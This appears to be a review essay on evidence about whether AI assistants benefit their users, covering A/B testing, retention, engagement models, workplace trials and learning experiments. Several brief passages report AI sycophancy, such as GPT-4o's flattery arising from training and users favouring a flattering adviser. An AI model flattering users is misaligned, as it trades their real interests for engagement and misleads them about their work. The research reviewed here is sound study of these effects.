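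Selection by A/B test is a weak form of optimisation. A decision to ship or not carries at most one bit of information, while training on ratings adjusts the model directly using a huge number of judgements. A/B testing has therefore probably had little influence on assistants so far. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4o's flattery came from training, and the A/B test failed to stop it. The influence of A/B testing would grow if companies began testing many small variants automatically, or fitting an assistant's personality to each user.

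### Isolating the effect of a better model on use

A company that gives everyone a new version on the same day has no A/B test to consult. Use may go up because the model is better, or because the launch was in the news. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes a way for companies to separate the two. Tribbia, who works at Google, starts from the fact that a new version usually improves more at some tasks than at others, so the quality people experience depends on what they use it for:

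experienced quality = sum over tasks of (share of the person's use × rated quality at that task)

In Tribbia's artificial data, the last version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone whose use is 80% coding and 20% creative writing gets 0.8 × 4.41 + 0.2 × 3.77 ≈ 4.28, and someone with the opposite mix gets about 3.90. Both have the same version and were exposed to the same launch publicity. The method subtracts the average score for that version, then checks whether people with higher scores use the assistant more. It uses each person's mix of tasks from the first seven weeks, so that people who later took up coding because the model had become good at it don't distort the result.

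Tribbia tested this method on 100,000 simulated users with a known effect built in. It recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days, and about 100% after a correction for noise in the measured mix of tasks. Without the adjustment for versions, it recovered only 63%. The noise correction isn't safe to apply everywhere, since it turned a nearly perfect estimate for session length into one that was 15% too high.

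The method may work less well on real users. In the simulation, coding scores 0.71 points higher than writing in the first version and 0.64 higher in the last, so people who code have the higher score throughout, and the method is largely comparing coders with writers. It adjusts for subscription type and earlier engagement, but if many employers began telling programmers to use AI halfway through the period, the estimated effect of quality would include some of the resulting extra use.

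Even if all the assumptions of Tribbia's method held, its outcomes would still be active days, session length and the risk of leaving. The method could show that a better coding model makes programmers use it more, but the data can't show whether they finish better software.

### Do people leave a tool that fails them?

A serious argument for using retention as a measure of benefit is that most people who use an assistant could quickly switch to a rival, go back to a search engine or do the job themselves. If they keep returning for months, and especially if they keep paying, the simplest explanation is that the assistant helps them. Anyone who claims that millions of regular users are wrong about their own interests should have some evidence.

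Microsoft researchers tested part of this argument by deliberately making a search engine worse. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, describe a 47-day experiment with 2.2 million people, half of whom got results from an older, less accurate ranking system. On the first day, that half made 3.66 queries per session, over 2% more than the control group's 3.57. Their number of sessions also rose for three days and then declined, though the drop became statistically significant only after almost two weeks.

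People with the worse results did come back less, as the argument predicts, but the drop was very small and slow to appear. Over the whole experiment, they were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the control group, a difference of about one day for every 67 people. Song and colleagues found no sign that more people abandoned the search engine altogether. One reason the effect was so small is that the old system left the top three results unchanged for most queries. Still, a company with a hundred thousand users and a two-week test would probably have detected only the extra queries.

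The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted said that the results of short tests rarely reverse over a longer period. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, which is what changes when a developer updates an assistant. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some protections against clickbait for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

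By analogy, people might use a more candid assistant less during a two-week test but more over two years. That is a good reason to run longer tests, though all of these long-run results still measure use rather than benefit.

Loyalty can also be hard to interpret when people do have an alternative. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. They could have used a newer model in the same app but chose the one that critics had called sycophantic. Their daily use would look the same whether they knew what was good for them or were the people GPT-4o served worst.

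### Crisps, salad and the decision to come back

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how people can keep using something they don't want. They compare a website to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato crisps. The guest may love them and want more, or he may wish someone would take the bowl away. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that he wanted a refill.

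The model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a deliberate self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The user looks at one item after another. Each has an average value v to the deliberate self and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the deliberate self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the impulsive self grabs the next item regardless. The average session then has this many items:

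1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the part of the session the user wanted, and the second is the part the user couldn't resist. The user gains v − W from each item in the first part and loses W on each item in the second, so the net value of a session is:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, the deliberate self stays away altogether. The table shows an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, in which the site changes only p, the pull of one more item.

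| Pull of one more item (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As p rises, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. Engagement peaks where the benefit reaches zero, and the user quits if p rises any further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only p changes. If the site had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with p at zero, sessions would also have grown to ten items, but the net value would have been 10. The company could not distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

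The model describes streams of posts and videos, whereas an assistant's users have to type something before they get more. An inviting question at the end of an answer may tempt them to continue in a similar way, but the model can't be used to estimate how strong this effect is.

In the model, return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length, because the deliberate self decides whether to come back. If someone who knows what a visit is usually worth keeps visiting, then the visits are worth more to them than the alternative. But in the table, raising p from 0 to 0.8 removes four fifths of the benefit without reducing the number of visits. Retention can therefore show that users consider a product better than nothing, but it may not fall when the product becomes much worse.

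### When a return visit is good evidence

A return visit is the strongest evidence of benefit when the user can see how the last answer turned out, pays to keep using the assistant, and could easily switch to something else. A programmer who renews her own subscription each month, after seeing whether the assistant's code ran, meets these conditions fairly well. The evidence is weaker if her employer chose the tool, if a notification prompted the visit, or if the assistant has stored months of her notes and preferences that she would lose by switching.

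Using retention to measure benefit also depends on the user judging the benefit correctly, which the model of two selves assumes. Most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and people in the sycophancy experiments were more willing to return to the adviser that flattered them.

People may return to a chatbot more often because the rest of their life has got worse. In the model, if W falls from 1 to 0.5 when p is 0.8, the net value of a session rises from 1 to 5.5, although the product hasn't changed. A man who has stopped seeing his friends has less to give up by spending the evening with a chatbot. If the chatbot contributed to his seeing them less, it would have raised its own retention by making him worse off. Researchers can look for this effect only by measuring users' lives away from the chatbot, ideally in an experiment where some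 people stop using it.

A company that relies on engagement and retention can also mistake successes for failures. A student who has learned to do her own statistics needs less help with them next term. A woman who used the assistant to get a parking fine cancelled may have no reason to open it again for months, and in the company's retention figures she looks the same as a user the assistant failed to help.

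## What have randomised trials at work found?

In a workplace trial, some staff are randomly assigned to work without an assistant, which provides a real comparison group. The trials differ mainly in what they measure. Employers want more or better work for their money, and employees want better pay, shorter hours or an easier job. These outcomes can take months to change and depend on many other things, so most trials measure something that changes sooner, such as how fast people finish a task the researchers set. Results look best on these quick measures and weaken as the outcomes get closer to what employers and employees want.

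### Speed on a set task

In an early trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks and let a random group use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut that group's time by 40% and raised the quality of their writing by 18%, according to Bono and Xu's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024). People who wrote less well to begin with gained more.

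Bono and Xu, who work at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft assistant for people who manage a company's accounts and devices. They hired 181 freelancers to diagnose failed sign-ins and misconfigured devices at a simulated company. The group with the assistant scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, compared with 5.18 for the control group, and took about 30% less time. The time comparison controls for accuracy because people who skip hard questions also finish early.

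A quarter of the control group said they had used some other AI tool, usually ChatGPT, which the rules allowed. The trial therefore measured what Microsoft's assistant added to the tools people already had. A company deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know this, but the result probably understates the difference between having AI and having none.

Trials like these can't show how much of a working week the assistant would improve, because researchers choose the task, often one that suits the assistant, and participants work on nothing else.

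### Counting finished code

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials among software developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Developers who took it up completed about 26% more pull requests a week.

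| Company | Developers in the trial | Effect of taking up Copilot | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined, after exclusions | 4,867 | +26% | 10 |

The combined result has a standard error of about 10 points, so its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. Weighting the trials by precision gives Microsoft's about 64% of the weight. The manufacturer's trial had the most developers but gets only 6%, because everyone there had access within about six weeks.

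The results are this noisy because pull requests are rare and uneven. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers averaged fewer than one a week, and in most weeks a developer completed none. Accenture ran another trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

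The 26% estimate applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it, and many who were offered it did not take it up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails about five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Across Microsoft and Accenture, offering Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7% while the control group had no access, but the standard error was 3.6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no effect.

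Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect as an analyst without random assignment would have to, by tracking how developers' output changed when they adopted it. This gave a combined gain of 6%, compared with 26% from the randomised comparison, but at Accenture it gave 53%, compared with 18%. Some of the disagreement is noise, and the two methods average over somewhat different people, but as in advertising, the non-randomised estimate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the randomised one.

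Copilot seemed to help newer staff more. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among developers with less than the median tenure (between two and four years) and by 13% among the rest. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if Copilot helped both groups equally. The effect of being offered Copilot differed more clearly, at +15% for newer staff and −5% for the others, but newer staff were also more likely to start and keep using it.

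### What a finished pull request leaves out

A count of pull requests (reviewed sets of code changes) gives a one-line fix the same weight as a large feature, although Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. The count also doesn't measure whether customers wanted the feature or whether the code will need rewriting next year.

The Microsoft trial provided some evidence on quality. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, but the number of comments and the time until the code was accepted did not clearly change. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

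The count also leaves out the reviewers' time. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites records from software teams in which the time spent reviewing code rose by 441%. Those records don't come from a randomised trial, but they suggest extra work for reviewers that a count of each developer's output would miss.

Michels and colleagues suggest that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows developers down, on mature projects. This would help to reconcile Cui's 26% gain with the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial, though they acknowledge that no study was designed to test it. Cui's developers were doing their regular work at large, established companies, presumably much of it on existing code, so the age of the code is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

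The companies ran these trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers registered them only afterwards. Microsoft employs two of the six researchers and owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Two others had funding from an MIT programme on generative AI.

Assistants have changed a great deal since then. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a registered trial at an Indian IT services firm, ran in July and August 2026 with more recent models. It randomly assigned employees to no AI, GitHub Copilot with Anthropic's small Haiku model, or Copilot with Haiku and two stronger models. Each person spent seven hours adding features to an internal application whose code had never been online, and hidden tests graded the results. This design can separate the benefit of having any assistant from that of having a better one, and it measures whether the code works instead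 of whether a colleague accepted it. But the trial again used set tasks, and each participant worked for one day.

### Better answers, and who gains most

A trial with 758 staff at Boston Consulting Group found that AI improved quality by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities, and helped the weaker consultants most. But the firm's staff had already passed a demanding selection process. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 from outside any firm. The less-educated group had a high-school diploma and had completed at most half of a further course, while the more-educated group had gone beyond that.

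Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources of information, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some were randomly given access to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 in vouchers for better answers.

Without AI, the more-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores between people). The assistant raised scores by 1.242 for the less-educated group and 0.834 for the more-educated group. The gap with AI was therefore:

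0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 ≈ 0.14

About three-quarters of the original gap had closed. Less-educated people with the assistant also scored well above more-educated people without it.

One possible reason is that the assistant could do most of this task itself. If everyone had submitted its answer unchanged, the gap would have vanished regardless of what they knew. In practice, scores still varied and the more-educated group used the assistant somewhat better, but people who relied on it heavily did well even when they put little effort into the task. The experiment is good evidence that AI can narrow the gap in the quality of a finished document, but not that an employer would now hire the less-educated applicant or pay both the same. A Canadian development-research programme and a research network of the Inter-American Development Bank supported the work.

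AI doesn't always help weaker performers more. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. A business owner has to choose which problem to ask about and then carry out the advice, whereas the Argentinian task supplied the problem and ended with the written reply.

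### Sixty-six firms and their email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs and is a different product from the coding tool. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees, and half of them, chosen at random, received a licence. The firms were supposed to keep to this assignment for six months.

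Nobody had to use Copilot, and the control group could still use tools such as ChatGPT. On average, people offered a licence used it in 41% of weeks, though about 10% never did. Firms' averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A person's firm predicted their use better than their type of work did, perhaps because some firms offered more training or encouragement.

Microsoft's software recorded how people spent their time, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory. The table shows weekly averages. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

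| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.56 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Hours in online meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Hours in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

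Only the effects in the top two rows are distinguishable from zero. People spent less time on email while replying to about as many conversations. Meetings didn't get shorter, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. People didn't complete more documents, though there are signs that they finished the ones they wrote with colleagues sooner.

The two effect columns apply to different decisions. A firm that gives out 1,000 licences under similar conditions should expect about 1,290 fewer hours of email a week, not 3,560, because many people will seldom open the tool. The larger effect is relevant to someone deciding whether to use Copilot regularly, if that person resembles those who became regular users when offered it.

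The larger number also depends on what counts as use. It is calculated as if the whole difference between the groups came from people who became regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time. If trying Copilot once counted as use, the effect of use would be close to the effect of the offer, because about 90% of the people offered Copilot tried it.

The email measure can overstate the time people spend on email, because a session begins when someone opens an email and continues until 15 minutes pass without another. A person who glances at a message every ten minutes while writing a report is counted as spending the whole hour on email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may come from fewer interruptions rather than less reading and writing. Fewer interruptions are also a benefit, but they don't free up the same number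 of hours.

Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains why email changed and meetings did not. People can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but shortening a meeting needs everyone to agree. For the typical participant with a licence, only about 12% of close colleagues also had one. Results were similar for people with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of colleagues had a licence on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team changes how it works.

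Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. Microsoft checked the paper for privacy problems, but the researchers had full control over the results they presented.

### Pay and recorded hours in Denmark

None of these workplace trials measured pay. The best evidence on earnings comes from a study without random assignment, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development.

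Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't. But records from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 show that these users already earned more. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, as in the eBay test, with the release as the dividing line. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours through December 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. They also found none among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

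This method assumes that the earnings of users and non-users would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT appeared, so the main estimates subtract that trend. The result also holds when Humlum and Vestergaard use only the differences in chatbot use that come from employers' policies, which are less likely to reflect an individual's ambition. The assumption could still fail if, for example, people took up chatbots because they expected their careers to stall, which could make a real gain look like no change.

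The method would also miss an effect that reached everyone, such as a fall in translation rates that hit translators whether or not they used chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, because the 11 occupations kept a steady share of the country's total earnings and hours. When asked directly, 97.7% of chatbot users and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

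The 2% limit is less surprising given how small the time savings were. The 2025 version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard) put them at 3% on average. If employers had passed all of that on as pay, earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the data rule out. If they had passed on a third, the rise would have been 1%, which the study could easily have missed.

The one change in the official records was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation since November 2022. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers, but they were too few to raise the average. It isn't clear that chatbots caused the moves, since people who have just changed jobs have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Two research centres, one for applied AI and one for entrepreneurship, funded the study, and Statistics Denmark helped run the survey.

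### What a UK department could and couldn't find

British government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly by asking staff how much time it saved. A three-month pilot with more than 20,000 civil servants reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. That is about 2.2 hours a week, compared with the 1.3 hours a week saved on email by people offered Copilot in the 66-firm trial.

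*Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an estimated saving of 19 minutes a day at the Department for Work and Pensions. The evaluation surveyed a comparison group, but managers did not hand out the licences at random and nobody took measurements beforehand, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) was more sceptical. The department gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. About a third of licence holders returned a week-long diary recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

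The evaluators sensibly corrected these estimates by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. In estimates from chat transcripts, such extra tasks instead count as large savings. Treating an extra task as worth nothing is probably too harsh, but it prevents trivial work from inflating the total.

After the correction, most kinds of task still showed small time savings, with the largest in writing. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. Of the people who returned a diary, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. But the evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement.

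This is weak evidence that there was no benefit, though some newspapers could fairly have reported it as "no evidence of a benefit". The department did not compare any measure of output between people with and without licences, and the colleagues' view came from a discussion with six people. The random 30% could have been the start of a proper trial if the department had also followed a random group of staff without licences. The department itself says its evaluation lacked a counterfactual.

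### Where two saved hours can go

If a policy officer spends five hours of a 40-hour week drafting briefings, and an assistant cuts this by 40%, she saves two hours, or 5% of her week. A trial that measured only drafting would report the 40% reduction. This difference explains much of the gap between the large effects found on set tasks and the modest ones found in offices. The effect of the two saved hours depends on how she and her employer use them.

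| What happens | What researchers would see |
|---|---|
| She overestimates the saving | Little or no difference in measured drafting time |
| Her drafts wait for someone else | Faster drafts, a longer queue, and the same output from the team |
| She improves her work | The same number of briefings, with higher marks from graders who don't know who had AI |
| She has an easier week | Less overtime or fatigue, with the same pay and output |
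| Her employer keeps the gain | More output per worker, with no rise in pay |

Several of these probably happen at once. Overestimation can't be the only explanation, because the 66-firm trial recorded less time on email without relying on people's own estimates. The drop in email outside working hours suggests that some people had an easier week, which is a benefit even if it doesn't appear in official records of hours. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other work tasks. For developers, work may be held up at code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a case study of a software company with several hundred engineers, takes its title from that problem.

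An assistant can also create work for people who don't use it. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of it. Extra work like this can make an assistant look better in a trial than it is. If the policy officer's longer, AI-written briefings slow down a colleague in the control group, the gap between them grows even though the department has gained less.

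Randomising whole teams would help with this, because colleagues who share work would mostly be in the same group. It would also let a team change its meetings and reviews together. Researchers would then need to track the same people's task performance, team output and pay, because pay alone can't distinguish a tool that doesn't help from one whose benefits went to the employer. None of the studies above tracked all three for the same people.

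A trial at a large technology firm comes closer to measuring the whole chain. According to its registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, the firm gave AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff for several quarters in 2024 and 2025. The listed outcomes include whether customers were satisfied and did further business with the firm, and how well their own businesses did.

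## Are people more capable after using an assistant, or only while they have it?

Almost all the workplace trials measured people while they still had the assistant. That suits an employer who will keep paying for it, but not someone who hopes to learn from it. A student who gets full marks on her homework with ChatGPT may have learned to solve the problems, or she may only have asked for the answers. Her homework could look the same in both cases, and she may not find out whether she can solve the problems herself until she sits an exam without it.

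### Taking the assistant away

Let P be a person's score on some practice work, and U the same person's score on a later test without help. Each has two possible values, depending on whether the person had the assistant during practice, so the assistant has two separate effects:

effect on assisted work = P(1) − P(0)

effect on unaided ability = U(1) − U(0)

To estimate both, researchers randomly give some people the assistant while they practise, then test everyone without it. The control group practises too, usually on the same problems. A negative effect on U therefore means people learned less than they would have by practising without the assistant, though they may still know more than when they started.

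### When the assistant does the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) used this design with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, about fifty mathematics classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

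Only the practice period differed between the groups. All classes had their textbooks and notes, and the control classes had nothing else. Some classes also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

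The table shows average scores. For the chatbot groups, these are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 10). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Its effect on them was probably between a 3-point loss and a 2-point gain.

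The drop in people's scores when they lose an assistant is a poor measure of harm. Students who used GPT Tutor scored half as high on the exam as in practice, yet they did about as well on the exam as the control group, which never had a chatbot. Scores fell less among students who used GPT Base, from 42% to 27%, but those students learned less than the control group.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. The developers in METR's first trial made a similar mistake when they thought AI had sped them up.

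Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students were copying GPT Base's answers without working through them. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent GPT Base that message, it was right only 51% of the time. During practice, its arithmetic errors lowered students' scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students did not do detectably worse on exam problems when GPT Base had tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problems, which is evidence against the explanation that the loss came from learning wrong methods.

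Adults learning at work can miss practice in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code none of them had used before. A random half had a chat assistant that could supply complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

In Anthropic's account of the trial, programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

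The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break the results down by question type, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The programmers with the assistant failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, since they had never used Trio before. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats this as a separate problem from losing a skill. The programmers also weren't slower with the assistant, though Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* notes that people have treated the trial as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

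### Giving up once the assistant is gone

An assistant might also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension questions.

A randomly assigned group worked through the practice problems with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem's solution, so participants could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Everyone could skip any problem with a button, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence. The table shows the results on the last three problems.

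| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass that check without being able to do fractions. After this check and a test of attention, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, compared with only 122 of the 163 in the control group. The exclusions had probably removed many of the weakest members of the control group but not of the AI group.

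In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared before the final problems, so both groups experienced the same interruption.

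With these repairs, the gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which was not significant. The reading experiment found a significant difference in skipping, but it had only 168 people after exclusions. The evidence that people did worse unaided is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

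Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers makes unaided work feel slower and harder than it did before. That is plausible, but participants received the same payment however many problems they solved. Someone who skips a tedious fraction problem may just have sensibly decided not to bother because solving it wouldn't earn them more, and might well persist in an exam that mattered.

### A trial in which ChatGPT helped

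Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect on learning. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in one room could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. Students in another room could use the web and the college library but no AI.

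Everyone then took a five-question test unaided. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help.

Access to AI raised scores on the first test, which had five questions, from an average of 56.3% in the control group by 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations), or about a third of a question. On a ten-question test a week later, the gain was 5.1 points, or about half a question. This was also 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The 95% interval for each gain runs from just above zero to about half a standard deviation.

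Both are intention-to-treat effects, and only about two-thirds of the students with access to ChatGPT used it, so the effect on those who did may be larger. However, the AI group was 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the immediate gain, which makes the result a week later especially useful.

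The essays students wrote with AI available were not clearly better than the control group's. A week later, the same students wrote essays without AI that graders found clearer and more relevant to the question, although the gain in overall quality was not statistically significant.

Students with access to AI did not finish sooner than those without it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the task more. When asked a week later how much AI had raised their score on the second test, they guessed 3.8 points on average, close to the measured 5.1. Students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25 points.

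### People who asked for hints

In all of these trials except the one in Turkey, the researchers compared people who used the same assistant in different ways. After Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the assistant.

People who had asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 5%, while those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. People chose how to use the assistant rather than being assigned at random, so asking for hints may not have caused the difference.

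The results for people who had the assistant but never used it suggest how much self-selection could matter. They solved 89% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, both without AI help. Access to an assistant they never opened is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more willing to work through the problems. A similar difference could explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups had done about equally well before the assistant appeared, but only on three easy problems, which may not have revealed such differences.

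Contractor and Reyes used the students' chat logs to separate those who worked with ChatGPT, mostly by asking for explanations, from those who had it do the work. The second group's essays were better by 0.54 standard deviations while they had access, but the advantage was gone a week later. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39%. These comparisons agree with Liu's but have the same weakness, and the groups of programmers were tiny.

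Randomly assigning the style of help would give better evidence. The Turkish trial came close, because it randomly assigned classes to get either answers or hints. But GPT Tutor, which gave the hints, also had the correct solutions, so the hints may not explain all of the difference between the groups. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access.

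### Why the results point in different directions

The table puts the effects on unaided scores in standard deviation units and shows some of the conditions that might explain them.

| Trial | What the control group did | What people gained by doing well | When the unaided test took place | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solved the practice problems with books and notes | Marks for both practice and exam | Same session | −0.19 |
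| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | Solved the practice problems alone | Nothing | Within minutes | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote the programs without AI | Nothing | Same session | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read, searched the web and wrote | Lottery tickets for test answers and essay quality | Same session, then a week later | +0.27 both times |

The gap between the Turkish and Middlebury results is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

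Whether people are more capable after using an assistant probably depends a great deal on the task. People get better at fractions by doing fractions, so an assistant that supplies the answer takes away the practice they would have learned from. At Middlebury, the tests covered facts and concepts, which students can learn by reading or hearing an explanation, and having ChatGPT draft a paragraph left them more time to do so.

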